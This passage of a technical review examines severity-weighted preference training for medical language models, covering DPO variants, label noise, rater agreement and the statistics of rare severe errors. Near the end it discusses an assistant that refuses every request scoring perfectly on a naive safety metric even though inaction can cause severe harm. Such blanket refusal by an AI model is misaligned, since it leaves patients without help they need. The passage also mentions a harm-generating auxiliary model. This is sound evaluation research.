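They then trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. For the smaller model they sampled five answers to each of 10,000 held-out prompts, and for the larger one four answers to each of 2,500. They counted the answers whose reward fell below a threshold chosen to catch egregious failures. RePULSe offered a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad answers, particularly where that rate was already low, even though it made half as many policy updates because all methods had the same budget of samples. Plots of CVaR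 led to similar conclusions.

RePULSe was compared with other reinforcement learning methods, not with DPO. Its advantage depended on training almost to convergence. With a weaker KL penalty, ordinary methods that trained for twice as many passes did better. A model that rarely errs may give the second model too little to learn from. The second model is also a hazard if someone steals it, because it is built to produce harmful text. Like training on CVaR, RePULSe needs a reward model that scores a response recommending an overdose well below a clumsy sentence. A developer who prefers DPO could use the second model to supply rejected responses.

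### Counting severe errors before and after

None of the training statistics can replace a count of severe errors. *DPO-Shift* (2025) tracks two of the most useful ones, the share of pairs with a positive margin and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. When displacement occurs, the first rises and the second falls. But a fall in log-probability may be harmless, and the Portuguese model's answers stayed the same while both statistics improved.

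The rate of severe errors in sampled answers would settle whether a wider margin makes such errors rarer. The direct test described earlier would provide this rate if developers also sampled the starting model, used the same temperature throughout and hid from the judges which version wrote each answer. The test should include some prompts likely to produce errors that the training pairs never covered.

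Suppose the starting model gives 40 dangerous answers in 10,000, plain DPO gives 12, and DPO with a severity offset gives 3. The wider margin would then have made severe errors rarer. If the offset version also gave 12, the wider margin would not have reduced severe errors any further. If it gave 60, the probability taken from the rejected overdoses would have moved to other dangerous answers.

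## Whether severity can be scored and its reduction measured

A severity weight, an offset and a count of severe errors all depend on someone deciding how bad each error is. The overdose in the running example has a severity of 100 by assumption. A developer would have to get the number from people or an AI judge, and they may not agree.

### Who sets the costs

Clinicians usually grade the harm from medical errors in words. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), they sorted harmful treatment steps into the World Health Organization's five classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. These classes rank harms but give no measure of how many mild harms would be as bad as one death. Choosing that number is as much a moral judgement as a medical one, so patients arguably have as good a claim to make it as doctors.

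A developer could instead infer the costs from people's choices between risks. The trouble is that people tend to overweight rare disasters. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated users who treat a probability p as if it were

exp( −(−log p)^γ )

With an exponent γ of 0.69, one of the study's settings, a person treats a risk of 1 in 1,000 as if it were about 1 in 44. A learning method built on the assumption that people use the true probability can fit such choices only by scoring the disaster as about 22 times as bad as they think it is. In simulations of a robot moving among pedestrians, a method that modelled this distortion made better choices for users who had it, but the simpler method did better for users who judged risks accurately. The study had no human participants, so the size of the effect on actual severity scores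 is unknown. A developer who used inflated severity scores and also limited CVaR would count the same caution twice.

### How well raters agree

Clinicians seem to agree less about how much harm an answer could do than about whether it is right. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used 12 reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, to judge errors deliberately inserted into medical answers. Two reviewers judged each of 117 cases, and they agreed in 69.2 per cent of them about whether the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Most disagreements concerned four kinds of error, including overconfidence and invented evidence. Without those, agreement rose to 84 per cent. Reviewers agreed strongly about dosage errors, which is encouraging for the overdose example, although a yes-or-no question can't distinguish a 10 mg dose from a 50 mg one.

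Raw agreement can be high simply because most answers are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a test of medical models in languages including Hausa, two raters agreed about harm in 82.8 per cent of 128 answers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22. Those figures imply that chance would have produced 78 per cent agreement. Nearly all the disagreements concerned unintelligible or evasive answers to an emergency. One rater looked for harm in the text, while the other also counted the failure to tell a patient what to do. The same ambiguity about omissions could affect any severity score, because most of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found were omissions.

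Other clinicians have agreed more closely. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), agreement on 64 tasks was 0.84 for potential harm and 0.94 for the correctness of the final answer. These figures use Gwet's AC2, which depends less than kappa on how common each category is, so the 0.84 is not directly comparable with the 0.22.

AI judges may be about as reliable as a second physician. In *IatroBench* (2026), which graded the harm caused by omissions, the AI judge Gemini 3 Flash gave the same grade as a physician 69 per cent of the time, and so did a second physician. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.571 for the AI judge and 0.578 for the second physician. Two AI judges can still disagree. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and o4-mini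 had a kappa of 0.856 on accuracy, 0.599 on whether an answer was harmful and 0.369 on how severe the harm was.

The two physicians in *IatroBench* were within one grade of each other 98 per cent of the time. That is good enough for a rough ranking of errors but not for precise weights, because a one-grade difference on Wu and colleagues' scale of 1, 8 and 24 multiplies a weight by 8 or by 3.

### What a wrong score does

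If a rater scores the overdose 10 instead of 100, Model B's total severity score for nine clumsy answers and one overdose falls from 109 to 19. Model A's total for 20 clumsy answers is still 20, so a developer who trusts the scores releases Model B, the more dangerous model.

The effect of a scoring mistake on training depends on how the score enters the loss. If the score is used as a pair weight, the overdose pair loses nine tenths of its initial influence. If the logarithm of the score is used as an offset, the offset falls from 4.6 to 2.3. The logarithm reduces the effect of both scoring mistakes and real differences in severity.

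A wrong label with a large weight can do more harm than a low score. Suppose 20 pairs compare 5 mg with 50 mg, and the labeller chose 50 mg by mistake in one of them. With equal weights, the best margin is log(19), or 2.9, in favour of 5 mg, the correct dose. If the mislabelled pair has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 10, the best margin falls to log(190/100), or 0.6. If the others have a weight of 1 instead, it is log(19/100), or −1.7, and the model learns to prefer the overdose.

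Tying a pair's weight to the severity of the rejected response protects against a careless click that rejects the correct dose, since that dose would have a low severity score and the pair would get little weight. The protection fails if the same judge picks the winner and scores the loser, because a judge who wrongly thinks 50 mg is correct may also think the correct dose, 5 mg, is dangerous.

### Noisy preference labels

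Label noise can hide severity even when a developer uses no weights. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) starts from the best margin under plain DPO, which is log(q / (1 − q)) if a share q of the recorded labels favours a response. Suppose 99 labellers in 100 reject the overdose and 60 in 100 reject the clumsy sentence, but one recorded label in ten is reversed. For the overdose, q is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.892, and the best margin falls from 4.6 to 2.1. For the clumsy sentence, it falls only from 0.41 to 0.32. The noise removes more than half of the larger margin and about a fifth of the smaller one, which weakens the argument that rankings alone convey severity.

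Weighting the labels can reverse this loss. To restore the original margins, labels against the overdose would need 12 times the weight of labels for it, while labels against the clumsy sentence would need only 1.09 times the weight of labels for it. Developers rarely know the noise rate, so Qu and colleagues train a small network to choose the weights. They adjust it until the model's preferences stay the same when software translates the prompt into Chinese and back. This method outperformed several versions of DPO in summarisation and dialogue, especially with moderate or heavy noise. But a model that consistently preferred the overdose would also pass the translation test.

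*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* introduces RW-DPO, which estimates how far to trust each label. Every pair gets a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, and the method assumes that the recorded label had the probability

w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m)

RW-DPO treats a pair as plain DPO would when w = 1, gives it no influence when w = 0.5, and reverses its label when w = 0. Training starts with a short period of plain DPO, after which RW-DPO compares each pair's margin with the typical spread of recent margins. If the margin is positive, meaning the model ranks the two responses as the label does, or only slightly negative, w stays at 1. In the language-model experiment, w began to fall once a margin was more than 0.85 spreads below zero. A penalty on low weights stops the method from discarding labels too freely.

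The researchers randomly reversed 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the labels on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. They compared its answers with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. As they reversed more labels, plain DPO's win rate fell from 45.9 to 34.5 per cent, while RW-DPO's stayed between 53.4 and 55.1 per cent.

Yet most of the pairs that RW-DPO flagged had not been reversed. When 10 per cent of the pairs were reversed, it flagged about 31 of the 100 reversed pairs in every 1,000 and 97 of the other 900. A rare severe pair could easily be among those 97. All margins start at zero, so a pair looks wrong when the other pairs train the model to favour the answer that its label rejects. If nearly every pair rewards long, direct answers, the model may learn to favour length. RW-DPO may then flag a pair whose label correctly ranks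 a short instruction to call an ambulance above a long and deadly home remedy.

A pair can lose nearly all of its influence. The lowest reliability weight possible at the experiment's settings was about 0.54, just above the point where a pair has no influence. At a margin of −3, a pair with that weight pushes the model with a strength of 0.008, compared with 0.95 in plain DPO. Multiplying the pair's loss by a severity weight of 100 raises the strength only to 0.78, which is still lower than in plain DPO without a severity weight.

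The experiments don't test this danger. They reverse labels at random or, in some simulations, according to features of the pair, and they don't break down the flagged pairs by severity. One result suggests caution, because it shows that a model can give better answers on average while misranking more individual pairs. With 30 per cent noise, RW-DPO's answers won more often than plain DPO's, but it ranked 61.2 per cent of clean test pairs correctly, against 65.3 per cent for plain DPO.

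RW-DPO works best when the data make the correct preference obvious. In simulations where only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5 had reversed labels, it found 95 per cent of the reversals, and 91 per cent of the pairs it flagged were in fact reversed. If the data include hundreds of sound pairs about doses, it might therefore catch a single pair that favours an overdose. A developer with only ten severe pairs could ask a pharmacist to check them all and then hold their reliability weights at 1.

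Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, instead change the loss to a symmetric one, such as σ(−m), for which the losses at m and −m always add up to the same constant. With such a loss, noise does not change which rewards minimise the average loss if fewer than half of the labels are backwards. They also prove that a policy improves on the reference model's average reward if its implicit rewards put responses in the right order.

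That guarantee concerns only the order of responses. If labellers reject the overdose 99 to 1, the average loss is 0.01 + 0.98 σ(−m). If they reject the clumsy sentence 60 to 40, it is 0.4 + 0.2 σ(−m). Both losses keep falling as the margin grows, so stronger agreement no longer produces a larger target margin. The symmetric loss resists noise partly because it discards the information about severity that plain DPO can draw from repeated labels.

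### Medical tests of DPO

Plain DPO has reduced severe errors in at least one medical test. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared nine versions of DPO on two models that interpret medical images. A physician and a medical student graded how badly the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Med misread images, using 40 cases for each of two tasks. After a calibration session, the two graders' agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.9 on a sample of 30 responses.

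The table gives the percentage of responses with minor and severe misreadings. For plain DPO, the chosen response was the reference answer and the rejected response was a false version of it written by GPT-4o.

| | Captions: minor | Captions: severe | X-ray reports: minor | X-ray reports: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.5 | 82.5 | 15.0 | 82.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0 | 85.0 | 17.5 | 77.5 |
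| Plain DPO | 30.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 57.5 |
| MMedPO | 17.5 | 67.5 | 35.0 | 60.0 |

(The paper's introduction puts the starting rate of severe errors in captions at 90 per cent, but that figure includes the minor ones.)

Kim and colleagues see this as a shift from severe to minor errors rather than a solution. The shift is still valuable. If a severe misreading counts as 24 and a minor one as 1, the expected severity score of a caption falls by 38 per cent, from 19.9 to 12.3, while the total error rate falls only from 90 to 80 per cent. With 40 cases, a rough 95 per cent interval for the fall in severe errors runs from 13 to 52 percentage points. The gap between plain DPO and MMedPO could easily be due to chance. It is also weak evidence about the effect of MMedPO's clinical weights, because the two methods used different training pairs.

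The X-ray results may hide an increase in omissions. After plain DPO, the reports covered 11.0 per cent of the findings in the reference reports, down from 15.8 per cent before training. A model that mentions fewer findings has fewer chances to get one wrong. DPO also had little advantage over supervised fine-tuning in answering questions about images. Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy from 38.7 to 41.0 per cent, and the nine DPO versions scored between 39.0 and 42.0 per cent.

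Kim and colleagues got a larger improvement with better pairs. They built 10,000 pairs around four common mistakes, such as confusing left with right, and changed only the relevant detail in each rejected answer. Plain DPO on these pairs reached 45.5 per cent, but the experts did not grade the new model's errors by severity.

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows how one average can hide a failure. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 8,200 patient records. DPO raised the accuracy of its treatment choices from 73.8 to 75.0 per cent, but the share of cases in which it named at least one correct initial diagnosis fell from 87.5 to 41.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that long passages common to both responses diluted the preference signal. Likelihood displacement might also explain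 the fall. In 300 of the 1,678 cases collected for preference training, the fine-tuned model had already chosen the right treatment and drug regimen, yet DPO still used its answer as the rejected one.

The same study compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which had slightly higher average accuracy (77.1 per cent against 76.7). But when physicians reviewed 100 cases without knowing who had written each answer, they chose the supervised fine-tuned model's answer as best in 51.2 per cent of comparisons, GRPO's in 26.2 per cent and the original doctor's in 22.7 per cent. They did not review any DPO answers, so this disagreement between accuracy and clinical judgement is not direct evidence about DPO.

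GRPO's reward also shows how a severity scale can give the same score to errors that are not equally dangerous. A starting hormone dose within 25 units of the recorded one earned full reward, and one within 50 units earned half. Doses further away earned nothing, so a dose 60 units too high scored the same as a tenfold overdose.

Another reason for mixed results is that DPO can reward the wrong words. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had three trained models score the same X-ray reports in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*. On correct reports, the model trained with plain DPO gave the medical terms the most reward of the three in 14 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for MMedPO and 59 per cent for the researchers' own method, FiRe-MPO. These percentages don't measure what share of each model's reward went to medical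 terms.

The researchers also found that a model trained with DPO can learn the style of the preferred answers instead of their medical content. Reference answers are often shorter and more structured than a model's own answers. When the references served as chosen responses, the model became better at ranking pairs but hardly more accurate about the images. FiRe-MPO avoids this by editing only the medically important words in the model's own answers and rewarding only the words that differ. On HuatuoGPT-Vision, its average score across medical benchmarks was 69.7, compared with 64.5 for DPO and 66.4 for MMedPO. These benchmarks measured accuracy and report quality but did not count severe errors separately.

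### A matched test of severity in dialogue

The most direct evidence that severity scores can change outcomes comes from a method that doesn't use DPO. In *Beyond Information Seeking*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose the next question to ask a patient, while a separate classifier made the diagnosis. The patients were synthetic, and each had one of nine conditions with overlapping symptoms.

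To create the training data, the researchers calculated how much each possible question would reduce the expected penalty for the final decision. They then fine-tuned two versions of the model to choose the question that would reduce it most. One version used a penalty of 1 for every wrong diagnosis, while the other used a penalty between 1 and 3, depending on the severity of the patient's actual disease. Both started from the same model and used the same patients, training settings and rule for ending the conversation.

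| | Equal costs | Severity-based costs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.913 | 0.931 |
| High-severity miss rate | 0.0690 | 0.0435 |
| Questions per patient | 2.51 | 2.29 |

The high-severity miss rate is the share of patients with a serious disease who did not get the correct diagnosis. A disease counted as serious if its severity was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 667 of the 1,000 test patients had such a disease. Misses fell from 46 to 29. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction in the miss rate runs from 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points.

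This comparison used one training run of each version, and the versions differed in more than whether penalties varied with severity. Both set the penalty for giving no diagnosis at 0.5, so the severity-based version penalised wrong diagnoses more heavily on average. A third version with the same, higher penalty for every wrong diagnosis would separate the effect of varying penalties by severity from the effect of raising them. HSA-DPO's ablation has a similar weakness.

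The result still shows that modest severity differences can matter without reducing overall accuracy. It is weaker evidence about rare disasters, because two thirds of the patients had a serious disease.

### Applying costs when the model decides

A developer can train a model to estimate probabilities and take the severity of errors into account only afterwards, when choosing an action. Suppose an assistant checks drug orders and can either stop an order or let it through. Let p be the probability that the order contains an overdose. Stopping a correct order is a false positive with severity c_FP, and letting an overdose through is a false negative with severity c_FN.

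The expected cost of stopping the order is (1 − p) c_FP, and the expected cost of letting it through is p c_FN. Stopping is at least as good when

(1 − p) c_FP ≤ p c_FN

c_FP ≤ p (c_FP + c_FN)

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If an unnecessary check has a severity score of 1 and an overdose has a score of 100, the assistant should stop any order with at least a 1 in 101 chance of being an overdose. If someone mistakenly scores the overdose at 10, the threshold rises to 1 in 11. An order with a 5 per cent chance of an overdose would then go through, although its expected severity under the correct score is 5. The hospital could correct the mistake by changing one number, whereas correcting a wrong severity weight in DPO would require retraining the model. The hospital and the maker of the hospital video game could also use the same model with different severity scores.

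The method needs accurate probabilities, and for rare errors even a small inaccuracy can push the estimate across the threshold. It also suits a choice between two actions better than open-ended writing. A developer could apply it to written answers by having a second model estimate the chance of a severe error and send risky answers to a pharmacist.

Without training, small models are poor at using the stated severity of mistakes to make decisions. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on 200 cases from 20 datasets. They asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. They then stated how severe each of the two possible mistakes would be and asked for a decision. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of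 their decisions contradicted their stated probabilities. The models also changed their probabilities after being told how severe the mistakes would be, although the evidence was the same.

Supervised fine-tuning reduced both problems. After training to write out the calculation, three of the larger models made the wrong choice for their stated probability in fewer than 2 per cent of cases with familiar wording. They did worse when the costs were presented in a form unlike any in training. Yamin and colleagues also trained models to notice when a prompt left out one of the costs. Before training, models that answered directly identified what information was present or missing in 11 to 43 per cent of cases. Afterwards, one model did so in 85 per cent of cases and the other five in at least 93 per cent.

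These tests measure whether a decision follows from the model's belief, not whether the belief is correct. They also treated one error as at most 10 times as severe as the other, so they don't show how a model would handle an overdose that is 100 times as severe as an unnecessary check.

### What an evaluation needs

An evaluation should report the number of errors at each level of severity before combining them into a score. A reader who thinks an overdose should count as 10 instead of 100 can then recalculate the result. The scoring guide also needs a rule for omissions, and at least two people should grade some of the same answers.

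Rare errors require much larger tests than most of those above. In the running example, model A gave no overdoses in 1,000 answers and model B gave one. If these were test results, the 95 per cent interval for the true overdose rate would be 0 to 0.37 per cent for A and 0.003 to 0.56 per cent for B. These intervals overlap so much that the test could not show which model was more dangerous.

Suppose plain DPO gives 12 severe errors in 10,000 answers. If a severity-weighted version gives 3, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.035). If it gives 6, the observed rate has halved, but that could easily be luck (p = 0.24). Detecting a true halving 80 per cent of the time would take about 38,000 answers from each model. These calculations assume that answers are independent. Several answers to the same prompt would not be, so they would provide less information than answers to the same number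 of different prompts.

Clinicians can't read that many answers for every experiment. An AI judge could screen them, with clinicians checking everything it flags and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many severe errors it misses. Developers can also include a larger share of risky prompts than real users send, then adjust the results for how often such prompts occur in practice.

The direct test described earlier, which compares severity-aware training with plain DPO on the same pairs, also needs several runs of each version, because a lucky run could be mistaken for a benefit of severity scores.

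Doing nothing is another useful baseline, because an evaluation that counted every refusal as safe would give a perfect score to an assistant that refused every request. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37 per cent of their cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested.
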